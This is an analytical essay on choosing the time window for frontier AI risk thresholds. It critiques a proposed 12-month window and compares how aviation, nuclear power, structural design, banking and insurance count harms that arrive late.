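# Choosing the time window of AI risk thresholds: 12 months against harms that take years

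## What does the time window of a risk threshold decide?

A risk threshold is a limit a company or regulator sets in advance on the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept from an activity. Regulators of aviation, nuclear power, shipping and spaceflight use such limits, and researchers have proposed them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models. Every risk threshold needs a time window, the period within which a harm must occur to count. A one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is a much stricter limit if it covers a century than if it covers a week.

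The time window can determine whether a company may release a model. Suppose a model released today helps a small group with the early steps of making a biological weapon. The group finishes the weapon three years later and kills many people with it. If the company's risk threshold counts only deaths in the 12 months after release, the estimate it compares with the threshold will include none of these deaths, even if the company foresaw the attack and estimated its likelihood correctly.

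### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, suggests a 12-month window for AI. It defines risk as the combination of likelihood and severity of harm. Severity can mean deaths, injuries or economic damage, or an event that tends to lead to harm, such as a terrorist group acquiring a biological weapon. A plot would count towards a threshold on acquisition earlier than towards one on deaths, because a group acquires a weapon before it kills anyone with it.

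To show what such a limit might look like for AI, they offer a template in which a model may add at most Y percentage points to the chance that cybercriminals use it to do economic damage of size X. The template has no time window, and Y has no definite meaning without one, because an increase of one percentage point over a month is far more alarming than the same increase over a decade.

A limit on the risk a model adds is a limit on marginal risk, which is measured against a stated baseline without the model. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer marginal risk where AI worsens a danger that already exists. The window affects this estimate too, and can raise it as well as lower it. For example, a group might carry out an attack in 30 months without the model but in 10 months with its help. The model then causes one extra attack over a 12-month window but none over five years, because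 the attack happens either way, although its victims die sooner with the model.

In practice, AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of risk thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards, and it serves as a stand-in for risk. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that this approach mainly captures whether harm is possible and often neglects outside factors, such as how many attackers there are and what they intend. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of company policies, gives one developer a score of 4% for setting a risk tolerance. The reviewers judge that the developer's capability thresholds work only as implicit tolerances, and its policy leaves the term "severe harm" undefined. They ask for a maximum acceptable risk, ideally expressed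 in terms of probability and severity.

A capability threshold has no time window of its own, because testing what a model can do doesn't require forecasting when harm will occur. But a risk threshold's time window can affect where a company sets its capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. A company first defines a risk threshold, then builds a risk model that maps the pathways from a model's abilities to harm, and finally looks for the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the risk threshold. If the risk threshold excludes harm after the first year, the estimated risk at each level of ability is lower, so the company sets its capability threshold higher and its safeguards start later. The effect is weaker than it would be under a mechanical rule, because the researchers want risk thresholds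 only to inform these decisions while risk estimates remain unreliable.

### The passage that suggests 12 months

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* discusses time in only a few sentences, after a point about how many kinds of accident a threshold covers. American regulators of rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three hazards together, close to the sum of the old limits. A threshold that covers less should be lower, because it applies to a smaller part of the overall risk.

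Koessler and colleagues apply the same reasoning to time. They write that, all else equal, a shorter period calls for a stricter threshold because it contains a smaller fraction of the overall risk. On this reasoning, a company that would accept a 1% chance of a disaster over ten years should accept only about 0.1% over one year.

They then describe a trade-off in which longer periods are more comprehensive but shorter periods are easier to assess. The first claim is true almost by definition, since any harm that occurs within 12 months of a release also occurs within ten years of it. The second is an empirical claim about forecasting, and they support it only by noting that aviation has thresholds per flight-hour and nuclear power has them per reactor-year.

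For AI, they suggest 12 months because it "may align well with the yearly business cycle", and give no other reason for this length. They also acknowledge that developing biological weapons, for instance, may take several years and would then fall outside the window. They cite no source for the several years, do not estimate how much harm would go uncounted, and propose no remedy. The proposal reads more like a first suggestion than a recommendation.

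A risk threshold can also limit where harm is counted. The American nuclear regulator counts individual risk within 1 mile of a plant and societal risk within 50 miles. For AI, Koessler and colleagues say that the territorial scope may need to be unrestricted, since companies provide their services globally and harm may occur anywhere. One could argue in the same way that the time window should be left open, since harm may occur at any time. They presumably don't go that far because distant years are hard to assess.

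### Three meanings of "per year"

A threshold "per year" sounds as if it had already settled the time window, but the phrase can refer to three separate things.

One is the exposure unit, the amount of activity over which a rate of harm is stated. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects safety limits from many fields, gives limits per hour of flight for aircraft, per launch for rockets, per year of operation for damage to a reactor core, and per lifetime for the extra cancer risk from impurities in medicines.

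The activity period is the stretch of activity being judged, for example one year of a model's deployment. The follow-up period is how long after the activity an assessor keeps counting its harms. An exposure unit of one reactor-year does not set the follow-up period. If a reactor releases radiation during that year and a neighbour dies of cancer twenty years later, the unit alone does not determine whether the death counts.

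The difference can reverse a decision. In an invented example, a company deploys a model throughout 2027, and two regulators each allow it "one expected death per year". (Expected deaths are the sum of the possible numbers of deaths, each multiplied by its probability.) The company estimates 0.4 expected deaths in 2027 from quick forms of misuse, and 3 in 2029 from slow projects that the model will help with during 2027.

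One regulator counts only deaths that occur during the year of deployment, so its total is 0.4 and the model passes. The other counts deaths that result from a year of deployment, whenever they occur, so its total is 3.4 and the model fails. Both have the same evidence and the same numerical threshold, and they disagree only about the follow-up period.

Repeating the estimate every January does not remove the disagreement. The estimate for 2029 would include the deaths expected that year, but by then the group would have had the model's help for two years, and the company could no longer withhold that help.

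Koessler and colleagues mix some of these meanings. They introduce temporal scope as the period "taken into account for harm to materialize", which is a follow-up period, but their examples from aviation and nuclear power are exposure units. The examples show that other industries state rates over different amounts of activity, not that any industry stops counting deaths after an hour or a year. The remark about biological weapons makes sense only if the 12 months limit the follow-up period. If the 12 months were just an activity period, a weapon that took several years to build would stay in scope as long as the model had helped during that year.

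### Converting a threshold from one window to another

Where risk is constant, a short formula converts a limit for one year into a limit for several. Let p be the probability of a harmful event in any one year, and assume that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. The probability of at least one event in T years is therefore

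P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^T

When p is small and T is not too large, this is close to p × T. An annual risk of 0.1% gives 0.996% over ten years, compared with 1% from multiplication. For large risks, multiplication gives too high a figure. At 10% a year, the formula gives about 65% over ten years, while multiplication gives 100%.

The European standard for structural design, EN 1990, states the same safety target for two different periods, so it is a useful check on the formula. Standards Malaysia's *Eurocode* (2010), a national edition of the standard, expresses the target as a reliability index, β. A higher index means a safer structure, and the probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For the middle class of structures, which includes homes and offices, the minimum index is 4.7 for a reference period of one year and 3.8 for 50 years. The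 probability of failure is therefore about 1.3 in a million over one year and 70 in a million over 50 years.

The table turns all three classes of structure into failures per million and compares the standard's 50-year targets with those that the formula yields.

| Class of structure | Index, 1 year | Failures per million, 1 year | Formula's result for 50 years | Index, 50 years | Failures per million, 50 years |
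|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low consequence (greenhouses, storage buildings) | 4.2 | 13 | 670 | 3.3 | 480 |
| Medium consequence (homes, offices) | 4.7 | 1.3 | 65 | 3.8 | 72 |
| High consequence (grandstands, concert halls) | 5.2 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 4.3 | 8.5 |

For homes and offices, the middle class, the formula gives an index of 3.83, which rounds to the standard's 3.8. In the other rows, the probabilities are off by factors of about 1.4 and 1.7, because the standard changes both indices by 0.5 from one class to the next, which does not keep the probabilities in a ratio of 50. *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the committee responsible, still gives the 50-year target of 3.8 as the central reference value in the second generation of the standard, though national authorities can set their own targets.

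A designer can therefore describe one and the same office building as meeting a limit of 1.3 in a million or a limit of 72 in a million. The second number is 55 times larger and the building is no less safe. Anyone who compares risk thresholds across industries without first checking the periods can make an error of that size. (The figures are not predictions of how often buildings fall down, either. Standards Malaysia's text calls them notional values for calibrating design rules, and they leave out human error.)

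The standard also limits the formula to cases where the main uncertainty comes from loads whose yearly maxima are statistically independent, as one might assume for wind or snow. The risk from a hidden weakness in a beam is not independent from year to year, because the same beam is there every year. If the building stands through its first few winters, that is some evidence that the beam is sound, so the risk over 50 years is less than 50 times the risk in the first year.

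The formula depends on two assumptions that are doubtful for AI. The first is that risk stays constant from year to year, although a model's users, its safeguards and an attacker's alternatives all change. The second is that there is no delay between the start of an AI-assisted attempt and the harm it causes. Suppose that help from a model in 2027 creates a 1% chance of an attack, which can only come in 2029. The probability of an attack in the first 12 months is zero, so the formula gives zero for any number of years, but the true probability over three years is 1%.

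A stricter limit can therefore make up for a short window only if some of the risk falls within that window. If a model's risk is spread evenly over ten years, a regulator with a 12-month window can account for the other nine years by dividing its limit by ten. But if all of the risk lies in the third year, the model will pass even if the regulator divides the limit by ten thousand.

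## Why does aviation count per flight-hour and nuclear power per reactor-year?

Koessler and colleagues mention flight-hours and reactor-years to support their claim that shorter periods are easier to assess. Regulators in both industries chose a unit based on the activity that creates the risk. An aircraft creates most of its risk while it flies, and a reactor creates risk all year round.

### Where one in a billion comes from

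The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wants each catastrophic failure condition of an airliner to have an average probability of at most about one in a billion per flight-hour. A failure condition is a state caused by one or more faults or errors, such as the loss of all flight controls. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit is one in ten million for conditions that might kill a few people, and one in 100,000 for conditions that would seriously reduce safety margins.

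The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current guidance for manufacturers, traces the figure to Britain in the 1960s. While certifying Concorde, the British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours. It estimated that aircraft system failures caused roughly 10% of these accidents, and concluded that such failures should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight-hours.

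Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which the regulator found impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it since. The International Federation of Airworthiness gives the same reasoning for the final step, and reports that European regulators plan to apply one in a billion to electric aircraft carrying passengers over congested areas. Accident statistics can also be given per flight or per departure, but the Federation favors hours because it thinks the time people are exposed to a risk relates best to their lives.

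AI researchers usually quote aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour from a 1988 FAA circular, which the agency cancelled in August 2024. The number is still right, but it is easy to misread. Koessler and colleagues give it as the limit for failures that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely, which a reader could take for a limit on the whole aircraft. Even in the 1988 circular, the FAA set the allowed probability for each failure condition separately, according to its severity. If an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, all at the limit, its systems will cause a catastrophe about once in ten million flight-hours, 100 times the quoted rate.

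The FAA adds that its probabilities are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. Meeting them is not enough if experience shows that a condition can occur. Manufacturers also generally can't use a low probability to justify a design in which one fault leads to catastrophe. They must assume that any single part will fail and show that the aircraft survives.

The hourly figure reflects a judgement about the several decades that a type of aircraft is in service. Under the FAA's requirement, nobody should expect a catastrophic condition to occur during the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours would fly 50 million hours in total. A probability of one in a billion per hour then gives 0.05 expected occurrences of any one condition over the life of the fleet.

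### Averages and hidden faults

To compare a design with the limit, a manufacturer calculates the probability of the failure condition on an average flight and divides it by that flight's length in hours. The result should match the expected number of occurrences over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by their total flight hours.

An average like this can hide a danger that is present for only part of a flight. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and has a probability of eight in a billion per flight. On ten-hour flights, dividing by ten gives 0.8 in a billion per hour, and the design passes. But for a risk confined to one phase, the FAA says manufacturers must treat the probability per flight as if the flight had lasted one hour, which gives eight in a billion per hour. That is too high even with the factor of three that the FAA may tolerate for imprecision.

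Long flights raise the opposite problem. A slow fluid leak may be harmless on a flight of average length but become critical on a longer one, so an assessor who looked only at the average flight would miss the danger. In such cases the FAA requires a better model of the flight.

The FAA calls a fault that nobody notices when it occurs a latent failure. A backup part, for example, may break and stay broken for hundreds of flights until the main part fails too. The assessor must count such a fault over its whole exposure time, which runs from when the part was last known to work until it is next known to work.

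In an example from the FAA's guidance, a hidden fault arises at a rate of four per million hours and the part goes 1,000 hours between checks. By the end of that interval, the probability that the fault is present is about 0.004. A second fault, which occurs in flight, has a probability of 0.25 in a million on a flight of 2.5 hours. The probability of both together is

(4 × 10⁻⁶ × 1,000) × (2.5 × 10⁻⁷) = 10⁻⁹ for that flight.

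An assessor who counted only hidden faults that arose on the same flight would use 2.5 hours instead of 1,000 and get an answer 400 times too low.

The design in the example still fails, even though the combined probability is low enough. The FAA separately limits the probability of the hidden fault to one in 1,000, so at this failure rate the part would need a check every 250 hours. It also limits the probability of a catastrophe once the hidden fault is present. Otherwise an aircraft could fly for long periods one likely fault away from catastrophe.

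The FAA introduced these requirements in 2024 with its rule *System Safety Assessments*. The agency explains that its earlier regulations did not stop it from certifying an aircraft with a hidden fault that could combine with another to cause a catastrophe. The regulations also did not require inspections for such faults, although manufacturers and airlines carried them out as industry practice. Accidents and incidents had occurred partly because the standards were too weak. Manufacturers must now limit these combinations and list the necessary inspections among the aircraft's airworthiness limitations.

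A hidden fault is probably the closest thing in aviation safety to a slow weapons project that an AI model has helped. In both cases the cause comes long before the harm. The FAA keeps counting the fault until somebody can rule it out, however many flight-hours that takes. (The analogy has an obvious limit, since a mechanic can find and replace a broken valve but an AI company cannot schedule an inspection of a secret laboratory.)

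Aviation regulators have had little reason to worry about how long after an accident to count deaths, because most people killed in a crash die immediately. International accident statistics include later deaths only if they occur within 30 days.

### Why nuclear limits use calendar time

A parked aircraft cannot crash, but a nuclear plant is dangerous even when it produces no electricity. Its fuel still gives off heat and needs cooling after the reactor shuts down, and an earthquake can strike on any day. People living nearby bear the risk whether or not they use the electricity. Calendar time is therefore a good measure of exposure.

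A regulator could state a reactor limit per hour instead of per year without changing which accidents or deaths count. A year has 8,760 hours, so a limit of one in 100,000 per reactor-year is the same as about 1.1 in a billion per reactor-hour.

Regulators commonly set limits on core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and breaks down, and on large releases, in which a great deal of radioactive material escapes from the plant. Large releases are rarer because the containment building may hold after the core has failed. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* lists limits from a comparison by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. INSAG in the table is a group of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency.

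| Country or body | Core damage, per reactor-year | Large release, per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Japan | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Canada, INSAG | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Finland | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| France, Russia | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The limits on core damage differ by a factor of ten and those on large release by a factor of 100, although the unit is the same everywhere. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four other industries, gives the same core damage limits as the table for the United States and France. But its American limit for a large release is one in a million, ten times stricter than the table's, possibly because American regulators have used separate measures for all large releases and for early ones, which happen before people nearby can evacuate. This discrepancy should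 be resolved before anyone applies the American number to AI.

A limit per reactor also lets the total risk grow with the number of reactors. With roughly 400 reactors in the world, a core damage risk of one in 10,000 per reactor per year would mean an expected accident every 25 years, compared with every 250 years at one in 100,000.

Britain relies less on fixed numbers. According to Behrens and Özcan, its regulator mainly asks operators to show that they have reduced risks until the cost of reducing them further would be disproportionate to the benefit. Koessler and colleagues quote British figures, under which a risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

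These figures limit the chance that a person dies, so they aren't directly comparable to limits on core damage. A limit "per plant-year" would also let someone living near a site with two plants bear twice as much risk as the same yearly limit applied to the whole site. A limit on personal risk makes more sense per year of living there, however many reactors are nearby.

### Deaths long after the accident

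Radiation can kill within weeks at very high doses, but at lower doses the main danger is cancer, often decades later. The American nuclear safety goals of 1986 set separate limits on the risk of early death and the risk of death from cancer. As *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* notes, a plant should add less than 0.1% to each background risk.

In the United States in the 1980s, roughly one person in 2,000 died in an accident each year and four in 2,000 died of cancer. The goals therefore allowed a plant to add about one early death and four cancer deaths per two million people each year. An assessor who stopped counting at the end of the reactor-year would miss most of the cancer deaths, which occur later.

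British regulators also limit radiation doses, with higher limits for rarer faults. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives a limit of 1 millisievert for people outside the site when a fault's yearly probability is above 1 in 1,000, and 100 millisieverts when it is below 1 in 10,000. (The sievert measures radiation dose, weighted by damage to the body.) A dose of 100 millisieverts causes no prompt deaths but slightly raises the chance of cancer later in life, so the rule uses the yearly probability of a fault to limit harm that may take decades to appear.

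Radiation protection has a formal method for counting harm that arrives slowly. Some radioactive substances stay in the body for years after a person inhales or swallows them, irradiating it the whole time. The committed dose is the total dose that will result from an intake, over the next 50 years for an adult and up to the age of 70 for a child. The rules assign all of it to the year of the intake.

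Suppose a worker inhales dust that will give her 1 millisievert a year for the next 50 years. (Real doses would decline over time.) The annual limit for workers is commonly 20 millisieverts. If her employer counted only this year's dose, she would be far below the limit. But the committed dose, which counts all 50 years, is 50 millisieverts, so the employer has already broken the limit.

If the employer ignored future doses and the worker inhaled the same amount every year, each year's intake would look harmless. But by the twenty-first year she would be receiving 21 millisieverts a year from the dust she had inhaled in all the previous years, and she would keep receiving a large dose even if she quit that day. The rules count the whole dose at the start because no one can prevent it later.

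An AI company could likewise count all the expected harm from one year of deployment toward that year, whenever the harm occurs. This total could be called committed harm, by analogy with committed dose.

Food regulators also combine a short unit with a long follow-up. For many chemicals, they set an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The unit is a day, but the limit also accounts for illnesses that begin later.

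The reactor-year is therefore poor support for a 12-month cut-off on deaths from AI, and better support for separating the unit from the follow-up period. But nuclear regulators can estimate roughly how many future cancers a radiation dose received today will cause, because scientists have followed survivors of the atomic bombs and other exposed groups for decades. AI developers have no comparable way to estimate how many attacks several years from now will result from the help a model gives today.

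### What could replace the flight-hour for AI?

A good exposure unit can be counted, and doubling the number of units roughly doubles the expected harm. Flight-hours and reactor-years meet both conditions reasonably well. For AI, the most obvious candidates are the query (one request to a model) and the deployment-year (one model in service for one year).

A company can easily count queries if the model runs on its own servers, but a heavily used service would need a very small limit per query. If a service answers a billion queries a day, aviation's limit of one in a billion, applied per query, would permit one catastrophe a day on average. To keep the rate to one per century, the risk per query would have to be below about three in 100 trillion.

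The larger problem is that a few queries carry nearly all the risk of catastrophe. If a company doubles its traffic by attracting students who want help with homework, the risk per query halves even though the company has prevented no attacks. The FAA prevents the same error when it stops manufacturers from spreading the risk of a landing over a ten-hour flight. A company could try to copy this remedy by measuring risk per dangerous query, such as a request about making viruses more transmissible, but attackers would disguise their requests or split them into harmless-looking parts. A project that lasts for months might also involve thousands of queries, none of which causes the harm alone.

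Developers who publish their models for anyone to download can't count queries. They also can't say when the deployment ends, which is a problem for measuring risk per deployment-year too.

In other ways the deployment-year is the better unit. A model, like a reactor, is available day and night, and misuse can begin at any time. But a model's activity in a year can vary enormously, from a thousand users to several hundred million, whereas a reactor's output stays within the limits of its design. A limit per model also lets total risk grow with the number of models, just as a limit per reactor lets it grow with the number of reactors. A company with five models could create five times the risk permitted for one. The problem is more serious for AI because a company can release another model far more easily than an electricity company can build another reactor. A single limit covering all of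 a company's models would avoid this.

Neither aviation's limit per flight-hour nor nuclear power's limit per reactor-year covers deliberate harm, so AI developers can't cite either as a precedent for putting a number on the risk from terrorists. The FAA's system safety analysis deals with failures, errors and outside events such as lightning and bird strikes, but its definition of an outside event excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. The American nuclear safety goals also left out sabotage.

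The calculation also changes when someone intends the harm. An aircraft designer can multiply the probabilities of two failures if they are independent. But an attacker who gets past one safeguard will look for a way past the next, and may share the method with others. The FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent, and it generally does not allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable. By that standard, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) that defeated several safeguards at once would be a single failure. Copying aviation faithfully would therefore mean setting a design rule before calculating a rate.

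Counting by query instead of by year also makes incident data look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose ten deployment-years have passed without a catastrophe. If each year is independent and carries the same risk, this record is still compatible with a risk as high as 26% a year, at the 95% confidence level. Measured in queries, the same record would contain trillions of apparently successful trials, but the trials that matter are serious attempts to cause harm, and there may have been very few of those.

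Aircraft manufacturers combine failure rates for individual parts, so regulators do not have to wait for a billion hours of flying. The FAA admits that the data are often too imprecise for accurate estimates. Manufacturers can at least test many copies of the same valve under similar conditions, but there is no comparable failure rate for an attacker's skill and intentions.

Risk per deployment-year is also hard to measure when the model changes during the year. The FAA's method assumes that a part fails at a roughly constant rate after any early defects and before it wears out, and that airlines maintain the aircraft as approved. A manufacturer that modifies the aircraft must at least check whether the old safety assessment still applies. An AI company may give a model new tools or change its safeguards several times in a year, while users discover new things to do with it, so one deployment-year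 may cover several systems with different risks. A regulator could start a new assessment after every important change, but this would not account for uses that people discover between changes.

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries, AI developers and policy experts, who discussed comparing AI with those industries. The OECD's account of the discussion has a section entitled "Beware the analogy". Participants warned that frontier AI is new and constantly changing, there is little data on past incidents, and the risks of general-purpose systems are hard to estimate. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

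That objection is a good answer to anyone who thinks a young technology can't have risk thresholds. Aviation supports it too, since the British regulator used rough estimates and round numbers to set its limits for Concorde, the first supersonic airliner it had to certify. But the regulator could start from the accident record of earlier airliners, and an hour in Concorde exposed passengers to broadly the same kinds of danger as an hour in any other aircraft. The generality of AI is a harder problem. One model may write poetry, control industrial equipment and help with virology, and an hour of use carries different dangers in each case.

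The participants also warned against applying one standard to every kind of risk where the evidence differs. They noted that cybercrime is an established problem, while the risks of autonomous AI are newer. The unit of exposure might also need to vary by risk. Where an AI system controls machinery, its mistakes may resemble equipment failures, so an hour of operation could work well. For the risk that AI helps someone with biological weapons, a deployment-year with a long follow-up period seems more sensible.

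The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its probability limits because too many different circumstances can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate a meaningful figure. It requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. AI companies similarly use capability thresholds to decide on safeguards while their risk estimates remain poor.

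## Why would a one-year window suit AI?

Measuring risk per flight-hour or reactor-year doesn't determine when an assessor should stop counting deaths, so the case for 12 months rests mainly on the business cycle. Koessler and colleagues did not develop that argument, but more can be said for it.

### The business-cycle argument

Large companies run on annual routines. The board approves a budget, auditors check the accounts, and executives' bonuses usually depend on the year's results. If a company states its risk limit over the same period, directors can decide how much risk to accept at the same meeting where they set the budget for safeguards. A ten-year limit has no obvious place in these routines, so it is easier to put off.

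A one-year window also makes it easier to hold executives accountable. An executive who promises to keep risk below a limit for the next 12 months will probably still be in the job when that period ends, but is much less likely to be there after ten years. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds may tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. That temptation is presumably stronger if nobody can check an estimate until the person who made it has left.

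Annual figures are also easy to compare. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and many allow the same one-in-a-million risk of death per person per year. Limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year. Because both limits cover a year, readers can directly calculate that the second is 100,000 times stricter.

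Planning and comparison require an annual unit, but they don't require anyone to ignore later harm. A 12-month cut-off could distort the comparison with the American nuclear safety goals. Those goals include later deaths from cancer, so an AI figure that left out later deaths would look better than it should.

Accountability is hard to achieve because catastrophes are rare. If 100 companies each take a 1% risk of catastrophe over a year, about 99 of them will finish the year without one. If they each take a 10% risk, about 90 still will. A board therefore learns very little from a year without a catastrophe about whether an executive kept the promise. It can learn more by checking whether safeguards worked as planned and whether the risk estimate was honest, and it can do this just as well for harm expected in later years.

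### Why banks look one year ahead

Banks have faced a similar choice, and their regulators recorded the reasoning. A bank holds capital to absorb losses when more borrowers than expected fail to repay. To work out how much capital it needs, the bank must decide how far ahead to count losses.

*Credit Risk Modelling* (1999), a paper by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of banking regulators from major economies, describes a survey of 20 large banks in ten countries. Most of the banks looked one year ahead for every kind of loan. A minority looked five years ahead or counted losses until each loan fell due, and some said they might use more than one horizon.

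The banks that chose a one-year window justified it by citing six things that typically happen within a year. Most of these have a rough equivalent in AI.

| What a bank can do or learn within a year | Closest equivalent for an AI company |
|---|---|
| Raise new capital | Raise money for compensation or better safeguards |
| Remove future risk from its loans | Withdraw a model or restrict its use |
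| Get new information about borrowers | Get new information about how people misuse a model |
| See newly published default rates | See new incident statistics, if anyone publishes them |
| Prepare budgets, capital plans and accounts | Prepare budgets, safety plans and accounts |
| Review loans for renewal | Decide whether to keep a model in service |

A bank's ability to raise capital or remove risk is a reason to stop counting losses after a year, because the bank can deal with later losses when the time comes. The other entries, including the one about budgets and accounts, are only reasons to reassess the risk after a year.

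The Committee was not very impressed by the banks' reasons, which it thought generally favoured "computational convenience" over a better model. It also noted that the banks did not appear to test whether a different horizon would change their results. In its view, a year is reasonable only if the bank can raise enough capital in that time to offset all later losses, or can eliminate them by selling loans or buying protection against default.

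The Committee's evidence does support the claim that shorter periods are easier to assess. Models of market prices typically forecast only a few days ahead, so a bank can repeatedly check their forecasts against what happened. Credit models that forecast a year or more ahead would need an impractical number of years of data to be checked to the same standard.

A short horizon can still be misleading for a loan that lasts several years. The Committee reproduces a table of how often companies change credit rating within a year. A company rated BBB, which is fairly safe, has a 0.07% chance of defaulting in that year. But it also has a 6.5% chance of slipping to BB, where the yearly chance of default is 1.32%, and smaller chances of falling further.

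If the same odds apply in the following year, the BBB company has about a 0.19% chance of defaulting in its second year, nearly three times the chance in its first. Its risk over two years is 0.26%, whereas doubling the first year's risk would give only 0.14%. Many of the companies that default in the second year were already in trouble in the first, but a bank that counted only defaults would have recorded no loss on them that year.

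Some banks deal with this by counting the fall in a loan's value as soon as the borrower's rating drops, even if the borrower is still paying. An AI threshold based on acquiring a weapon, rather than on deaths, would work similarly. But a weapon acquisition would be harder to detect than a borrower's decline, because borrowers send their accounts to the bank and a group planning an attack will try to hide.

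AI companies also do badly on the Committee's test. Withdrawing a model prevents further misuse through the company's service, but people keep the help they have already received. A company cannot withdraw a model that it has published for download. Raising capital doesn't solve the problem either, because money can compensate some victims but cannot offset a death the way it offsets a bad loan.

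### How insurers handle claims that take decades

European insurance law looks like a better precedent, because insurers deal with harm that arrives slowly. Under the EU's Solvency II rules, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive 99.5% of possible outcomes over one year, so only a loss expected about once in 200 years should exhaust it. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, the EU insurance authority's published text of the rule, says that this capital must cover all quantifiable risks.

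Asbestos shows why harms that take years to appear are difficult to insure. People who inhale the fibres may develop cancer decades later and then claim against a former employer. The employer's insurer may have sold the policy that covers the claim decades earlier. Asbestos claims contributed to losses that nearly ruined the Lloyd's of London insurance market in the early 1990s.

Solvency II requires an insurer to set aside the expected cost of all its existing claims, including those it will pay after the first year, plus a margin for the cost of the capital needed to support them. It must also hold capital for a bad year. If new evidence raises the expected cost of claims in 2050, the insurer records the increase as a loss now.

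Actuaries call this the one-year view of a liability. Shapland (2019), of the consultancy Milliman, explains that it includes payments during the year and what the year's events imply for later payments. The traditional alternative is the ultimate view, which covers all the uncertainty until the insurer has paid the last claim. *On the lifetime and one-year views of reserve risk* (England, Verrall and Wüthrich, 2019) connects the two in a single framework.

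*Solvency capital requirement and the claims development result* (Munroe, Zehnwirth and Goldenberg, 2018) gives an example of how much depends on the view. An insurer expects to pay existing claims over ten years. The table gives the expected cost and the extra cost in a 1-in-200 bad case. Asterisks mark extra costs calculated here from the paper's standard deviations, assuming costs are normally distributed.

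| What the insurer counts | Expected cost | Extra cost in a 1-in-200 bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Payments in the first year only | €1.86 million | €0.19 million* |
| All payments, as estimated after one year (one-year view) | €7.14 million | €0.58 million |
| All payments, as finally known (ultimate view) | €7.14 million | €0.80 million* |

An insurer that counted only the first year's payments would miss 74% of the expected cost. It would also hold about a third of the capital that the one-year view suggests, because it would ignore what a bad first year implies about later ones. Munroe and colleagues call a calculation of this kind naive and show that it normally leaves the insurer with too little money to recover from a bad year. (They think that €0.58 million is too cautious, though. They prefer to start from a 1-in-200 year of payments and add the increases in later costs that would follow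 from it.)

A formula relates the two views. Let L be the total cost of the claims and L₁ the payments in the first year. Then

Var(L) = Var(E[L | L₁]) + E[Var(L | L₁)]

Here Var is the variance, a measure of uncertainty, and E is the expected value. The one-year view measures Var(E[L | L₁]), which is how much the estimate of the total cost may move once the insurer knows the first year's payments. The remaining term is the uncertainty the insurer expects to have after that year. The ultimate view includes both terms. In the example, the one-year term is roughly half of the total variance, again assuming a normal distribution.

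The one-year risk may be much smaller for claims that take longer to emerge. Suppose an insurer in 1960 had covered asbestos manufacturers and received hardly any claims. Another year of data would probably have changed its estimate very little, so its one-year risk would have looked small even though its eventual losses would be enormous. Munroe and colleagues assume that new data fit the insurer's existing model. When the data don't fit, they say, revising the model requires outside input. Asbestos was arguably such a case, and AI misuse could easily become another.

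An insurer's one-year view can fail badly, but even then it is more complete than a 12-month cut-off on deaths from AI. The insurer sets money aside for all the later claims it expects, and uses the year only to limit how much bad news it must prepare for. Under the cut-off, an AI company would leave out both the later deaths it expects and the uncertainty about them.

The rules also aim to leave an insurer with enough money after a terrible year to pay another company a fair price to take over its remaining claims. An AI company could perhaps transfer its legal liability, but that would not make the people whom a future attack would kill any safer.

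### Does AI have a yearly cycle?

AI companies have financial years like other companies, but their models change much faster. In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported how long each model had led its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. The longest lead since then, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks.

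The seven-week figure somewhat overstates how often the lead changes, because Epoch AI counts any increase in the estimated score as a change of leader, even if it falls within the margin of error. Epoch AI says that several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

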